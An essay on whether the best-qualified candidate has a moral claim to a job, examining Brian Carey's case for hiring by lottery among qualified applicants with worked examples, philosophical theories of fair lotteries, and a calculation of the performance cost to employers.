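Germany's constitution gives the best applicant for a public post something close to a legal claim to it. Many people think she also has a moral claim, and that it extends to private jobs. If they are right, a lottery among minimally qualified candidates wrongs her whenever she loses to someone less qualified, however much it helps other people.

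Brian Carey, a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *Justice in Hiring* (2024) that the best-qualified candidate has no claim to the job. He thinks employers usually act unjustly when they prefer the most qualified candidate, and that many of them ought to draw lots instead. The law firm with the paralegals needs only the weaker conclusion that it may hire by lottery.

### The argument in six steps

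Carey's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Work gives people more than pay. It lets them develop skills, contribute to society, form social bonds and win recognition. Most people cannot easily get these goods elsewhere, because modern societies expect everyone who can work to do so.
2. Jobs are scarce, so each sufficiently qualified candidate has a strong claim to equal consideration, and an employer needs a weighty reason to prefer one of them.
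3. Being the most qualified does not give a candidate a right to the job.
4. Employers may protect themselves, and must protect the public, by rejecting people below a reasonable minimum. But a reasonable minimum already takes these interests and duties into account.
5. Differences in qualification above the minimum therefore usually cannot justify preferring one candidate to another.
6. If nothing else of moral importance separates the candidates, or the employer cannot find out what does, a lottery is often the fair way to choose.

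If the third step is right, the law firm may hold its lottery, as long as it does not let down its clients. The fourth and fifth steps, which would make the lottery a duty, are much harder to defend.

The second step also needs some defense, because in a healthy job market a qualified person whom one firm turns down will soon find work at another, so it may not matter much who gets any particular job. Carey answers that applying for jobs takes people's time and money and lowers their morale, so it matters when they are hired as well as whether. Suppose ten qualified people are looking for work and one suitable job opens each month. If employers hire the strongest candidate first, that person waits one month and the weakest waits ten. If employers draw lots, each person waits five and a half months on average.

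The average wait is five and a half months under both systems. A lottery spreads the waiting more evenly, but it does not give more people access to meaningful work, because the number of jobs stays the same. Spreading the wait matters most when stronger applicants keep arriving, since under ranking the weakest person may then never get a job.

### What the strongest candidate could complain about

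A very gifted candidate may come out on top with little effort, and the weakest candidate may have worked hardest. Carey uses this point, taken from the political philosopher Shlomi Segall, to answer the strongest candidate, who might say that she deserves the job because she worked harder than the others. Segall's *Should the best qualified be appointed?* (2012) calls the supposed claim of the best qualified "groundless".

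Ranking rewards effort only some of the time, but a lottery ignores all effort above the minimum. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing a book on equal opportunity in the London Review of Books in 2002, observed that people want their prospects to depend at least partly on their own choices. A student who earns a paralegal certificate raises her chance at the law firm from zero to one in twenty, but nothing she learns after that improves it. This is a real drawback of the lottery, though it does not give her a right to the job.

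Many defenders of desert would not appeal to effort anyway. In *In Defence of Desert*, the Oxford political theorist David Miller imagines two people who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree, but only the agile one succeeds. Miller would reward the successful rescuer more, and he thinks institutions that track desert usually look at achievement. Usain Bolt deserved his gold medal for the 100 meters, however much he owed to good genes. But a job, unlike a medal, is given before the work is done. As Carey notes, Miller denies that a job is a prize for past performance.

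The candidate could also complain that she had a legitimate expectation of getting the job. Carey again follows Segall in holding that employers owe candidates an honest statement of the rules, which a firm gives by announcing its lottery in advance. This seems right for anyone who starts preparing after the announcement. Someone who spent four years training because employers had always ranked candidates has a better complaint if the rule changes a month before she applies. But her complaint is about timing, and an employer can meet it by giving enough notice.

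George Sher, an American philosopher, offered a subtler defense of merit. He argued that hiring people for their qualifications respects them as agents because it responds to what they have chosen to do with their lives, while hiring them merely because they need the job does not. Carey replies that an employer who recognizes that candidates have made themselves sufficiently qualified is already responding to their choices. Carey adds that respect for agency should also take into account what each candidate could go on to do with the job.

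The first reply only partly succeeds, because it covers only the choices that helped a candidate meet the minimum qualifications. The second is stronger, because a job can widen anyone's choices, including those of people who have had few so far. Together, the replies show that a lottery need not be disrespectful, but not that it respects people's past choices as well as ranking does.

Miller's own argument for hiring on merit is that people deserve pay that matches the value of what they produce, and that merit hiring makes a match more likely. But if a job pays $60,000, a candidate who would produce work worth $60,000 is a better match than a stronger candidate who would produce work worth $80,000. Carey mentions this odd consequence in a footnote, where he suggests that Miller's view might require employers to turn down overqualified candidates.

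Carey's main replies are that matching pay to output can matter less than, say, another candidate's need for affordable healthcare, and that an employer could pay a less qualified lottery winner less at first and offer raises for good performance. But to set the lower starting pay, the firm would have to measure the winner's qualifications in detail, which the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary. It would be simpler to start all recruits on the same pay and base raises on their work.

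Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can deserve a wage. A wage is one half of an exchange. Someone who pays for seeds at a garden shop is entitled to them, but people would not normally say she deserves them. Napoletano also sees no injustice when a rich worker with several good offers takes a job that pays less than her work is worth. A defender of desert could say that she waived what she deserved, but Napoletano answers that deserving something, unlike having a right to it, gives a person no claim to waive. If Napoletano is right, this also supports Carey, because even a candidate who deserved the job would not necessarily have a right to it.

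Qualifications still matter. Gosseries (2012), in *Equality and Non-discrimination in Hiring*, an introduction to Segall's paper, explains that for Segall they give society a reason to appoint someone but do not give her a claim to the job. On this view, a hospital that passes over the best surgeon for no good reason fails its patients but does not wrong the surgeon. Gosseries doubts that the reason and the claim can be separated so neatly. Segall thinks society should use jobs to help the worse off, so why isn't the applicant who would help them most entitled to the job? One answer is that a duty to choose someone is often owed to somebody else. If you promise a friend that you will hire the best caterer for her wedding, you owe this to your friend, and the caterer cannot complain if you break the promise.

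### What the employer could complain about

Carey points out that an employer who claims the freedom to hire whomever it likes is also claiming the freedom to refuse people because of their race. Some libertarians accept that, and he simply assumes they are wrong.

A more modest version is harder to dismiss. The British philosopher Matt Cavanagh, whose *Against Equality of Opportunity* (2002) Waldron was reviewing, discusses a small-business owner who hires the first minimally qualified person to walk through the door. Hardly anyone would force him to keep looking for someone better. The same discretion would allow a law firm to use a lottery, but it would also allow the firm to rank candidates. To show that firms have a duty to use a lottery, Carey must also show that preferring the best candidate is wrong. He rightly argues that employers may not put their own trivial gains ahead of other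 people's serious interests, but a much better employee is often more than a trivial gain.

Employers also want a margin against mistakes, which ranking gives them. Carey's answer is to raise the minimum until it includes the margin, but this can exclude a lot of capable people. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a reliability of 0.8, half of them are truly good enough for the job, and scores follow a normal curve:

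| | Cut-off at the average score | Cut-off 0.44 standard deviations higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who pass | 500 | 330 |
| Share of them who are not good enough | 15 percent | 5 percent |
| Capable people who fail | 74 | 186 |

The higher cut-off reduces the share of unsuitable recruits by two-thirds, but more than a third of the capable applicants now fail. On Carey's view, they would all have had a claim to an equal chance if the employer could have identified them as capable.

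Another worry is that a firm that draws lots while its competitors rank candidates may end up with weaker staff. Carey would have governments regulate hiring across a whole industry, so that no firm gains an advantage by ranking. But national regulation would not reach foreign competitors, and it would not help a firm that adopts a lottery on its own. If rivals are free to rank, Carey could still say that a firm should set a higher minimum because a low one would burden it more, but the standard for being sufficiently qualified would then depend on how other companies hire.

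Carey accepts that an employer may choose an exceptionally good candidate over others who pass. He discusses a fashion company choosing its lead designer and a school that could hire a teacher who is unusually good at inspiring disadvantaged students. He expects such cases to be rare. But performance usually rises steadily with ability, as Coward and Sackett found, so there is often no obvious point at which a good candidate becomes an exceptional one. An employer who wanted to rank candidates could therefore claim that most rounds of hiring included someone exceptional.

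### Surgeons and mortgage brokers

Customers, patients and the public also have an interest in who gets hired. Carey thinks that small differences in skill between surgeons may matter a great deal to patients, while small differences between mortgage brokers or car salespeople may not. Customers might even do better with a car salesman who is less good at selling. (He adds that someone hiring the captain of a whaling ship might be morally obliged to pick the least qualified applicant.)

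He therefore allows that a hospital may sometimes rank its surgeons. If one surgeon loses 2 percent of patients and another loses 3 percent, and each performs 200 operations a year, choosing the first saves about two lives a year. But Carey insists that the hospital's reason is the lives saved, and that qualifications matter only as a sign of them. They can be a poor sign, because the second-best heart surgeon may save just as many people as the best, and the most talented one may be reckless. A hospital choosing between an established surgeon and a promising junior may have no way to tell which will do more good.

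*Against Equal Opportunity*, a review of Cavanagh's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes a similar point about doctors. John may be the best physician among the applicants to a medical school, but Mary is keen to work in Appalachia, where doctors are scarce, and may do more for public health. The reviewer treats this as a broader kind of merit. Whether or not it counts as merit, an employer or school that appeals to the public interest has to consider what people will do in the job, and the top scorer may not be the best choice.

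The mortgage broker example is less convincing than it looks, because small savings add up across clients. Suppose a better broker finds loans with interest rates 0.1 percentage points lower. On a $300,000 loan, that saves the borrower about $300 in the first year, which seems trivial next to someone's access to meaningful work. But a broker with 100 new clients a year would save them about $30,000 in total in that first year, and more for as long as they kept the loans. Whoever gets the job will enjoy the goods of work, so giving up the $30,000 would achieve only a fairer distribution of the chances of getting it.

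Someone who adds up small losses will therefore often want to rank brokers as well as surgeons, while someone who thinks no number of $300 losses can outweigh one person's claim to a fair chance will side with Carey. Carey rejects utilitarianism, which would require adding up the losses, but he does not explain when many small losses should count.

He suggests instead that people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose rules for society without knowing their own talents, might prefer his approach over ranking because it minimizes their risk of missing out on meaningful work. This is wrong as stated, because if 60 people apply for three posts, someone who knows nothing about her own ability has a one-in-twenty chance under either method. A lottery does reduce her risk of losing every time. Rawls's choosers care a lot about the worst position they could end up in, so this may still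 persuade them, but they would have to weigh it against what society loses in output.

How much that lost output matters to the poor depends on the tax system. According to Gosseries, Matthew Clayton says in *Equality, Justice and Legitimacy in Selection* (2012) that the fairness of a selection procedure depends partly on whether taxes and transfers are in place, and that egalitarians need not oppose hiring the most productive people. If the state shares the gains widely, the people who lose out in hiring may be better off under ranking.

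### Does the minimum use up the employer's reasons?

Carey's argument for a duty depends heavily on his fourth step. He sets a moral minimum at the point where a candidate's interest in a chance begins to outweigh the extra risk of hiring that person. Because the employer's interests helped set this point, Carey considers them "baked in" and thinks the employer cannot appeal to them again to choose among those who pass.

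As it stands, this is closer to a definition than an argument. Someone looking for an apartment may refuse anything under 40 square meters because she needs the space, but she still has a reason to prefer 60 square meters to 45. Carey could reply that candidates, unlike apartments, have claims to fair treatment. But then fairness is overriding the employer's reason to want someone better, and Carey needs to show that it does so even when one candidate is much better than another.

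To see the difficulty, suppose five applicants would produce work worth $100,000, $90,000, $80,000, $70,000 and $60,000 a year, and even the last would be worth hiring. Suppose also that it is reasonable to ask the employer to give up an average of $10,000 a year for fairness. A draw among all five would give the employer $80,000 on average, which is $20,000 less than the best applicant offers. A draw among the top three would give it $90,000 on average. The minimum should therefore be $80,000, which excludes two applicants who would be worth hiring.

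The next month, the two strongest people do not apply. A draw among the other three averages $70,000, only $10,000 less than the best of them, so all three pass. The applicant at $60,000 now counts as sufficiently qualified, though nothing about that applicant has changed. Carey accepts that a minimum can vary with circumstances such as a school's budget or the skills of its existing staff. But a minimum that depends on who else applies is a softer form of ranking rather than a fixed standard.

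Carey could avoid this by always setting the minimum at $60,000, on the ground that anyone above it does the job acceptably. The standard would then be stable, but it would not account for the employer's interest in the extra $40,000 from the best applicant. He would have to argue separately that the employer should give up that gain.

He does point out that employers generally may not dismiss someone the moment a better worker becomes available, and that most people think this is right. Workers' interests therefore already take priority over employers' interests in some cases. The comparison might help, but it is imperfect because an applicant, unlike an employee, has not built a life around the job.

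Requiring employers to follow Carey's rule would also give them a strong incentive to raise the minimum. An employer who may not rank candidates can get much of the same result by setting the minimum so high that only a few people pass. Chicago's firefighter lottery, with its cut-off of 89, shows how many people a high minimum can exclude even when everyone above it has an equal chance. Carey assumes that employers set reasonable minimums and leaves aside what happens when they don't. That is a fair simplification for a philosophical argument, but turning his view into law would require a way to check the minimum, which would mean deciding how much an employer may be asked to give up.

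Carey's stated aim is modest enough that most of these objections don't defeat it. He writes that he would count it a success to convince readers that employers need to justify ranking candidates rather than take it for granted. His argument gives employers a reason to ask whether the differences they measure matter for the job, but it does not show that they must ignore differences that clearly do.

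### If not the best candidate, then whom?

One can reject the best-qualified candidate's claim to the job without endorsing a lottery. Segall rejects that claim as firmly as Carey does, but he would use jobs to make people's lives more equal overall. As a luck egalitarian, he sees a job as one of many goods that affect how well someone's life goes. In his view, justice therefore favors giving the law firm's job to the applicant who has been unluckiest in life, and he draws no line between sufficiently and insufficiently qualified applicants.

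Segall still thinks other values, such as preventing suffering, can require a hospital to hire the best surgeon even though justice does not, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Equality and Opportunity*. Carey holds that someone who falls below a reasonable minimum has no complaint of injustice, whereas Segall thinks that person may have one, but that other values can outweigh it. The reviewer complains that Segall says too little about how to weigh these values, which leaves "little in the way of actual policy guidance".

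Segall's view also challenges Carey's first step. If jobs are not special, society could compensate the losers with money, leisure or better public services, and it would matter less who was hired. Carey replies that in practice people get skills, company and recognition much more easily from a job than from anything else. This is plausible in present-day societies, though it is truer of some jobs than others. Carey says he would be happy if his argument succeeded only for the more meaningful kinds of work.

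Cavanagh rejects the goal of equal opportunity altogether. He thinks people who believe in it are trying to combine two incompatible ideas, that jobs should go to the most deserving and that everyone should have an equal chance. Talent varies, so a contest of talent cannot give everyone the same chance. A lottery above a minimum combines the two ideas by using ability to decide who enters the draw and then giving everyone in it an equal chance. But people below the minimum still have no chance, so the lottery does not remove the conflict that Cavanagh describes.

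Cavanagh argues that merit is mostly a matter of efficiency and that employers should have some discretion. He thinks discrimination is wrong when it treats people with undeserved contempt. On this view, an employer could use a lottery but would not owe one to anybody. Cavanagh wants a society in which everyone has some way to improve their life. Waldron thinks he misses part of what people resent about unequal opportunity. A woman whose parents and teachers invested in her brothers' potential and ignored hers has a grievance even if she still has hope.

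Carey would, in principle, let an employer consider other morally important differences between people who pass, such as a history of injustice against a candidate's group. He favors a lottery mainly because candidates' lives are hard to compare. One applicant might need the job to move to the same city as her partner and start a family, while another might need it to afford healthcare. There may be no fact about which of them would benefit more, and an interview panel that tried to find out would have to ask intrusive questions and rely on its own idea of a good life. A lottery treats the applicants' interests as equal because nobody can measure them well enough to rank them.

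No philosopher appears to have published a direct reply to Carey by late 2026, but *Using Affirmative Action as a Tiebreaker* (2026), in the same journal, defends a rival answer. Shalom Chalson and James Willoughby argue that when candidates are matched in competence, an employer should prefer the one from a disadvantaged or minority background rather than draw lots. They think such ties are common because employers measure competence badly.

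*On Using Affirmative Action as a Tiebreaker*, a summary for general readers, cites Australian research which found that, among students with roughly the same school grades, those from poorer backgrounds did better in their first year at university. It also gives the example of the first American astronauts, who had to be jet test pilots, which excluded all women. They also had to have degrees, although two of the seven men chosen had none. The example shows how an apparently objective minimum can exclude capable people while those who set it make exceptions for others.

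Chalson and Willoughby find ties only among the candidates who seem best to the employer, whereas Carey would ignore even large and well-measured differences between candidates who pass the minimum. An employer who accepts that its tests cannot separate the top few applicants therefore doesn't need Carey's argument to justify a draw among them, but it does need a reason to give them equal chances when some have had far fewer opportunities than others.

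## Whether an equal chance is a fair chance

Carey bases his case for lotteries on the difficulty of comparing candidates' interests, not on a general theory of why lotteries are fair. Philosophers who have such a theory usually start with two people who have equal claims to something they cannot share, such as a kidney. Most people agree that a coin toss is fair in that case. A coin toss is much less clearly fair when two job applicants both meet the minimum qualifications but one is plainly better.

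### John Broome on equal claims

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the British philosopher John Broome asked when fairness requires a random choice, and argued that utilitarianism cannot give an adequate answer. If two patients would benefit equally from a kidney, choosing either one directly does as much good as tossing a coin to decide, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss one.

Broome's own answer uses the idea of a claim, which is a reason to give someone a good because you owe it to that person. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains the theory roughly as follows:

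1. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment.
2. Fairness is purely a comparison between people. If two people have equal claims to one job, the only perfectly fair result is that neither gets it.
3. Leaving the job empty would be a waste, and we also have a moral reason to satisfy claims. Someone should therefore get the job, at some cost in fairness.
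4. A draw reduces that cost. One person still ends up with the job and the other without it, but the employer has at least given them the same chance.

On this theory a lottery is always second best. Piller gives the example of children who disagree about a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a coin toss. The children have a point about fairness, though their parents may reasonably ignore it. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, thinks this is a flaw in the theory and that fairness requires us to satisfy claims, not merely to treat them alike.

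Other philosophers defend lotteries by saying that a draw divides the good itself. If 60 equally entitled paralegals draw for three posts, each receives a one-in-twenty share of a post. Piller objects that when two people share a cake, nothing is left over, but after the paralegals have shared the chances, three of them also get a whole job. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of a book on lotteries, makes a related objection to Broome. It argues that if chances could make up for not getting a kidney, the losers should receive more of them than the winners, which is impossible. Piller replies that Broome never meant chances as compensation. On Piller's reading, the 57 paralegals who lose have received only equal treatment in one respect.

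Broome's theory may support an equal lottery above a minimum, depending on whether being better qualified strengthens a candidate's claim to the job. If it doesn't, as Carey and Segall argue, everyone who passes has an equal claim, and an equal draw is the fairest way to fill the post. But Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several. The firm's interest in better legal drafting still counts even if it gives no candidate a claim, and it may be strong enough to justify some unfairness. If being better qualified does strengthen a claim, Broome would generally give the better candidate a higher chance.

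### Peter Stone on bad reasons

Peter Stone, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, gives a simpler account in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010). He examines three reasons people give for drawing lots: they have no basis for choosing, a draw is fair, or a draw improves people's incentives. He argues that all three depend on a lottery making a decision without using any reasons, which he calls the "sanitizing effect". According to a summary of his position in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a lottery is appropriate when keeping out bad reasons matters more than keeping good ones, since it excludes both.

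In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) reserves fair lotteries for people whose claims are equally strong, because he believes the strongest claims come first when not all can be met. His account supports a lottery among paralegals of different ability only if their abilities make no difference to their claims, or if the firm cannot judge those abilities without introducing something worse.

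Stone has nevertheless long advocated choosing by lottery among college applicants who reach a threshold, according to *Lotteries instead of point-scores on exams* (2021), a blog post that quotes the Irish press. The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel favors the same system. Stone's two positions are consistent if exam points above the threshold are mostly a bad reason to choose one student over another. An employer could make the same argument about interviews, but less easily about a good test of drafting.

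*Lotteries are the fairest route to prejudice-free hiring* (Burke, 2022) applies this kind of argument to universities. Nathan Burke, a zoologist, thinks that hiring committees unconsciously associate men with competence, and proposes drawing lots among shortlisted candidates who meet the job's requirements. The committee could still be biased when it chooses the shortlist, so he would also make half the shortlist women. If two women and eight men qualified, he would cut the list to the two women and the best two men. Each of the four would have a 25 percent chance, and the other six men would have none. The committee would therefore still have to rank the men. A plain draw among all ten would give each person a 10 percent chance.

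It can also be hard to say whether the bad reasons outweigh the good ones. Suppose a man and a woman compete for each of 100 jobs, and the woman is the better candidate for half of them. A biased panel picks the better man in 45 of his 50 cases but the better woman in only 20 of hers. The panel chooses correctly 65 times, and a coin would do so about 50 times, so the employer is better off with the panel. But the better women would be better off with the coin, which would pick them about 25 times. Stone's formula doesn't settle whether the employer's loss under the coin matters more than these women's loss under the panel.

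If the panel could judge the work without seeing names, it might avoid the bias and still choose for good reasons, which would be better than a lottery. But hiding names would not help a woman who had received less training because of earlier discrimination, since her work might really be weaker.

A hiring method can keep out bias without giving everyone an equal chance. A firm that always hired the first qualified applicant in alphabetical order would not be favoring people it liked, but applicants with names late in the alphabet would rarely get a job there. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cavanagh thinks lotteries are just because they are impartial. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, puts more weight on equal chances, but he only requires them to be equal as far as anyone knows, so a biased coin is acceptable if nobody knows which way it is biased. He prefers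 a deliberate draw to a "natural" lottery when people suspect that the natural one is biased. Hiring the first qualified person to apply is a natural lottery of this kind, because people with friends at the firm are likely to hear about the vacancy first.

### Two paralegals and one job

Suppose a law firm has one post and two applicants, both certified paralegals. Nora's parents paid her living costs while she did two unpaid internships at other firms. Luis worked in a warehouse during the day and earned his certificate at night school. The firm gives them a drafting test with a pass mark of 70. Nora scores 88 and Luis scores 80, and both scores are accurate.

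| Rule | Nora's chance | Luis's chance | Principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 100 percent | 0 percent | The best-qualified person should get the job |
| Equal lottery | 50 percent | 50 percent | Everyone who can do the job has an equal claim to it |
| Lottery weighted by points above the pass mark | 64 percent | 36 percent | Stronger claims deserve better chances, but weaker ones deserve some |
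| Lottery with two tickets for Luis and one for Nora | 33 percent | 67 percent | Chances to learn should go to people who have had fewer of them |

Under ranking, money Nora's parents spent years ago helps determine who gets the job. Saunders objects to auctioning scarce goods when people have unequal wealth, because the rich can outbid people who need the good just as much. This objection applies a little to Nora's internships, but they also taught her to draft, and the firm will benefit from that skill however she learned it.

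Saunders distinguishes a fair lottery, in which everyone has the same chance, from a just lottery, which is an appropriate way to settle the dispute. A coin toss between people with very unequal claims is fair but not just. He says that selecting people by a relevant standard measures their claims, so a lottery is needed only when those claims are equal. If the drafting score measures how strong a claim each applicant has, Nora's is stronger and the firm should not toss a coin. If it only shows whether someone can do the work, Nora and Luis have equal claims once both score at least 70.

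The firm cannot use Broome's theory to decide which of these is right because, as Piller points out, the theory leaves open what people have claims to. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment than an old one, but if they only have a claim to medical attention, their claims may be equal. In hiring, Nora has a stronger claim than Luis if skill deserves a reward, but their claims are equal if everyone who can do the job is owed a chance at meaningful work.

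The odds in a draw weighted by merit, which seems a reasonable compromise, depend on whether the firm counts points from the pass mark or from zero. Nora scored 88 and Luis scored 80, which puts them 18 and 10 points above the pass mark. Counting from the pass mark gives Nora a 64 percent chance, while counting from zero gives her 52 percent. Nothing in the test shows which is correct. Some critics think it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for Broome's lotteries, though Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, defends him. Broome did not intend "proportion" to be very precise, which helps answer the demand for an exact figure but leaves the firm free to choose any odds from nearly even to almost two to one.

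*The Potential of Weighted Sortition* (2020) argues that any points system that weights candidates by disadvantage already contains a theory of justice, because someone has to decide which facts about people matter. It isn't obvious whether Luis should get two tickets or three. Night school is also an unreliable sign of hardship, since a lawyer's son might go there because the hours suit him. An equal lottery spares the firm these questions, but it also assumes a view of justice in which neither Nora's skill nor Luis's lack of opportunity should affect the odds.

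### The formal egalitarian: the draw ignores merit

Arif Khan and colleagues themselves write that the formal view excludes "capricious or random decision-making". A formal egalitarian would say that the firm knows Nora is better at the job, so tossing a coin ignores the one fact that ought to decide who is hired. Burke replies that merit still counts because candidates need it to get onto the shortlist, which is true but does not explain why merit should stop counting once they are on it.

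The economists Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) make a similar objection in *Fair Hiring Procedures*, saying that it would be unreasonable, inefficient or even illegal to randomize between candidates who are not equally suited to a job. Yet the procedure they recommend comes close to doing so. The employer decides in advance who will count as a strong candidate, interviews people one at a time, and hires the first strong one. A strong candidate interviewed on Monday therefore gets the job ahead of an even stronger one due on Tuesday. If the employer shuffled the order of interviews, every strong candidate would have the same chance of coming first, and the procedure would be a lottery among candidates who meet a minimum standard. Stopping early does save the cost of further interviews, but a firm that already has both Nora's and Luis's scores saves nothing by ignoring them.

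The lottery is easier to defend when the candidates are closely matched. The philosopher Brad Hooker rejects weighted lotteries using the example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. Even if the odds were 999 to 1 in favor of saving the life, he sees no reason to risk saving the finger instead. Piller thinks this example is misleading because the two people would benefit so differently. He instead imagines two colleagues who finish a task early, when only one of them can go home. If one did far more of the work, it seems unfair to let the other leave because of a draw, but a draw seems reasonable if one did only slightly more. Broome similarly finds it implausible that being very slightly less hungry than another person should reduce someone's chance of food from 50 percent to zero.

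Piller argues that Broome's theory can also accommodate the case with the large gap, because it is more unfair when a much stronger claim loses than when a much weaker one does. This would support a lottery between Nora and Luis, whose scores are fairly close, but not one with a minimum so low that it included both a beginner and someone with ten years of excellent work, unless extra merit creates no claim at all. An employer who thinks extra merit does create a claim could raise the minimum to narrow the range of ability in the draw, but this would exclude some capable applicants.

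### The luck egalitarian: the draw is luck too

A commenter on Burke's article complained that there is "enough bad luck possible in life without adding another source". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the objection more carefully. Luck egalitarians often accept bad results from gambles that people chose to take. But nobody could reasonably expect a patient who needs a kidney to stay out of a lottery for one, so a patient who loses has suffered brute luck. The reviewer concludes that the lottery is justified but still produces an injustice. Job applicants are in a less extreme situation because they can usually apply elsewhere, but most cannot afford to stop applying.

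Broome accepts that the loser has been treated unfairly in one respect, which is why he considers a lottery only second best. The luck of a draw is also independent of the luck of birth. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for 50 jobs, and the half who grew up with money are better prepared because of it. Ranking gives that half all the jobs, so 50 people are lucky in both birth and hiring, and 50 are lucky in neither. With an equal lottery, about 25 people are lucky in both, about 25 in neither, and the rest in only one.

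A luck egalitarian who cares about whole lives should therefore prefer the equal lottery to ranking. But if the firm gave all 50 jobs to the people who grew up poor, nobody would be unlucky twice. A luck egalitarian like Segall would presumably want something closer to this, and use equal odds only when employers could not tell who had been unlucky.

### The Rawlsian: the draw does not help those who lacked opportunity

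Nora has already had two good opportunities to learn the work, and an equal lottery is as likely to give the next one to her as to Luis. This should disappoint anyone who supports lotteries because they spread developmental opportunities. Suppose 60 paralegals apply for three posts, and 15 of them went to night school. An equal draw would give those 15 an average of 0.75 posts between them. If each of them had two tickets and everyone else had one, they would get about 1.2.

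Several supporters of college lotteries have proposed weights for this reason. *The Case Against Admissions Lotteries* cites the journalist Alia Wong, who suggested in The Atlantic that Harvard could set a demanding threshold, such as an SAT score of 1470, and then give extra weight to some applicants based on their neighborhood, school, income and race. An American employer could not safely use race this way. Weights based on income or schooling would be less risky, though someone would still have to choose them.

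Weighting the lottery does not help people who could not afford the paralegal course and so are not in the draw. Baker and Bastedo (2021), in *What If We Leave It Up to Chance?*, simulated lotteries for places at selective American colleges. The American Educational Research Association's summary, *Study* (2021), reports that lotteries could dramatically reduce the number of students of color, low-income students and men. This may be partly because many selective colleges already considered applicants' backgrounds, which an equal draw does not. The finding may not apply to an employer who currently ranks people by test score alone.

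A supporter of the lottery can reply that no single employer can bring about the fair equality of opportunity that Rawls wanted. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), his principle would require massive redistribution to offset the unequal starts that families give their children. The law firm cannot do this, and its lottery does not stop the state from trying. This is a good answer to the charge that the firm has acted wrongly, but a supporter who gives it concedes that the lottery does not achieve fair equality of opportunity.

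Saunders and Stone also disagree about whether Rawls's theory supports lotteries at all. According to Saunders, Stone thinks that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would have no special reason to want a lottery, since the worst outcome, not getting the job, is the same with or without one. Saunders answers that a chance of a job is itself worth something, so a person with no chance is worse off than a person who has a chance and loses. This may overstate what a chance is worth, since an applicant who loses the draw ends up without the job, just like one who never had a chance.

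Saunders makes a better point about ranking. Behind the veil, ranking offers the same odds as an equal lottery, but that may not be enough. Saunders gives the example of a school that has one place and always prefers a white child to an equally able black one. A person who imagined being equally likely to be either child would have an even chance of the place, but real children already have a particular skin color, so the black child has no chance. Luis likewise already has a particular level of drafting skill, so his real chance under ranking is zero. The comparison is limited, though, because drafting skill matters a lot to a paralegal's work, while skin color is irrelevant to learning.

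### A draw among the warriors

Suppose the warrior society, in which only the rich eat well, replaces its contest of strength with a draw among all the children who can lift a required weight. It has 200 rich children, 800 poor ones and 100 places for warriors. While the poor are underfed, 80 percent of the rich children and 10 percent of the poor ones can lift the weight. Once everyone eats well, 80 percent of each group can. The results of the two contests below are invented, while those of the two draws follow from these pass rates.

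| | A rich child's chance | A poor child's chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest, poor underfed | 47.5 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Minimum and draw, poor underfed | 33 percent | 4 percent |
| Contest, everyone well fed, rich have tutors | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| Minimum and draw, everyone well fed | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The draw raises an underfed child's chance almost sevenfold, but a rich child's chance is still eight times as high, because rich children are eight times as likely to be able to lift the weight. Feeding the poor children without holding a draw leaves the children with tutors well ahead. Williams required an equal chance of satisfying the grounds of selection. In this society those grounds are the minimum qualification, so food brings the society closer to meeting his requirement, but the draw does not.

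Arif Khan and colleagues say that their law firm has "split the difference" between a formal contest and a substantive distribution of opportunities. If the warriors wanted to reward strength, they would rank the recruits, whereas to spread opportunities to develop strength, they would favor the poor and might well accept some who had just failed to lift the weight. Neither aim leads to equal odds for everyone above a fixed line, and combining the two does not show where to set the line. A compromise can still be a sensible policy, particularly for an employer who needs competent staff and also cares about who gets to learn.

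The single principle that everyone who can do a job has an equal claim to it could also justify the whole procedure. It explains why people below the minimum are not in the draw and why everyone above it has the same chance, and Broome's theory explains why equal claims call for a draw. The principle is coherent, but it depends on the disputed view that extra merit gives nobody a stronger claim. It also applies only to people who already qualify. A warrior society could follow it perfectly while the poor went hungry, and would need another principle to explain why it ought to feed them.

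## What the employer loses by not ranking

A minimum qualification gives an employer some protection against hiring people who can't do the work. But most employers also want their staff to be good on average, and choosing by lottery instead of ranking lowers that average. Carey's argument is about whether employers are entitled to the higher average. A fairly simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the difference.

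### The calculation

Suppose 1,000 people take a test for 50 posts. Measure both their test scores and their later job performance in standard deviations from the average applicant. Validity is the correlation between the two. If performance rises in a straight line with scores, an applicant's expected performance is the validity times the score. With a validity of 0.4, someone who scores two standard deviations above average should perform about 0.8 above average. The same holds for a group:

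expected performance of recruits = validity × mean test score of recruits

If scores follow a normal curve, the mean score of everyone above a cut-off, in standard deviations above the average, is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of applicants above it. The top 5 percent begin at 1.645, where the curve's height is 0.103, so their mean score is 0.103/0.05, or 2.06. The mean is 0.399/0.5, or 0.80, for everyone above the average, and 0.242/0.841, or 0.29, for everyone above a cut-off one standard deviation below the average. Lottery winners are a random sample of those who pass, so on average their mean score is the same as that of everyone who passes.

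| How the employer fills 50 posts | Mean score of recruits | Expected performance, validity 0.4 | Expected performance, validity 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Lottery above the average | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lottery above one standard deviation below the average | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

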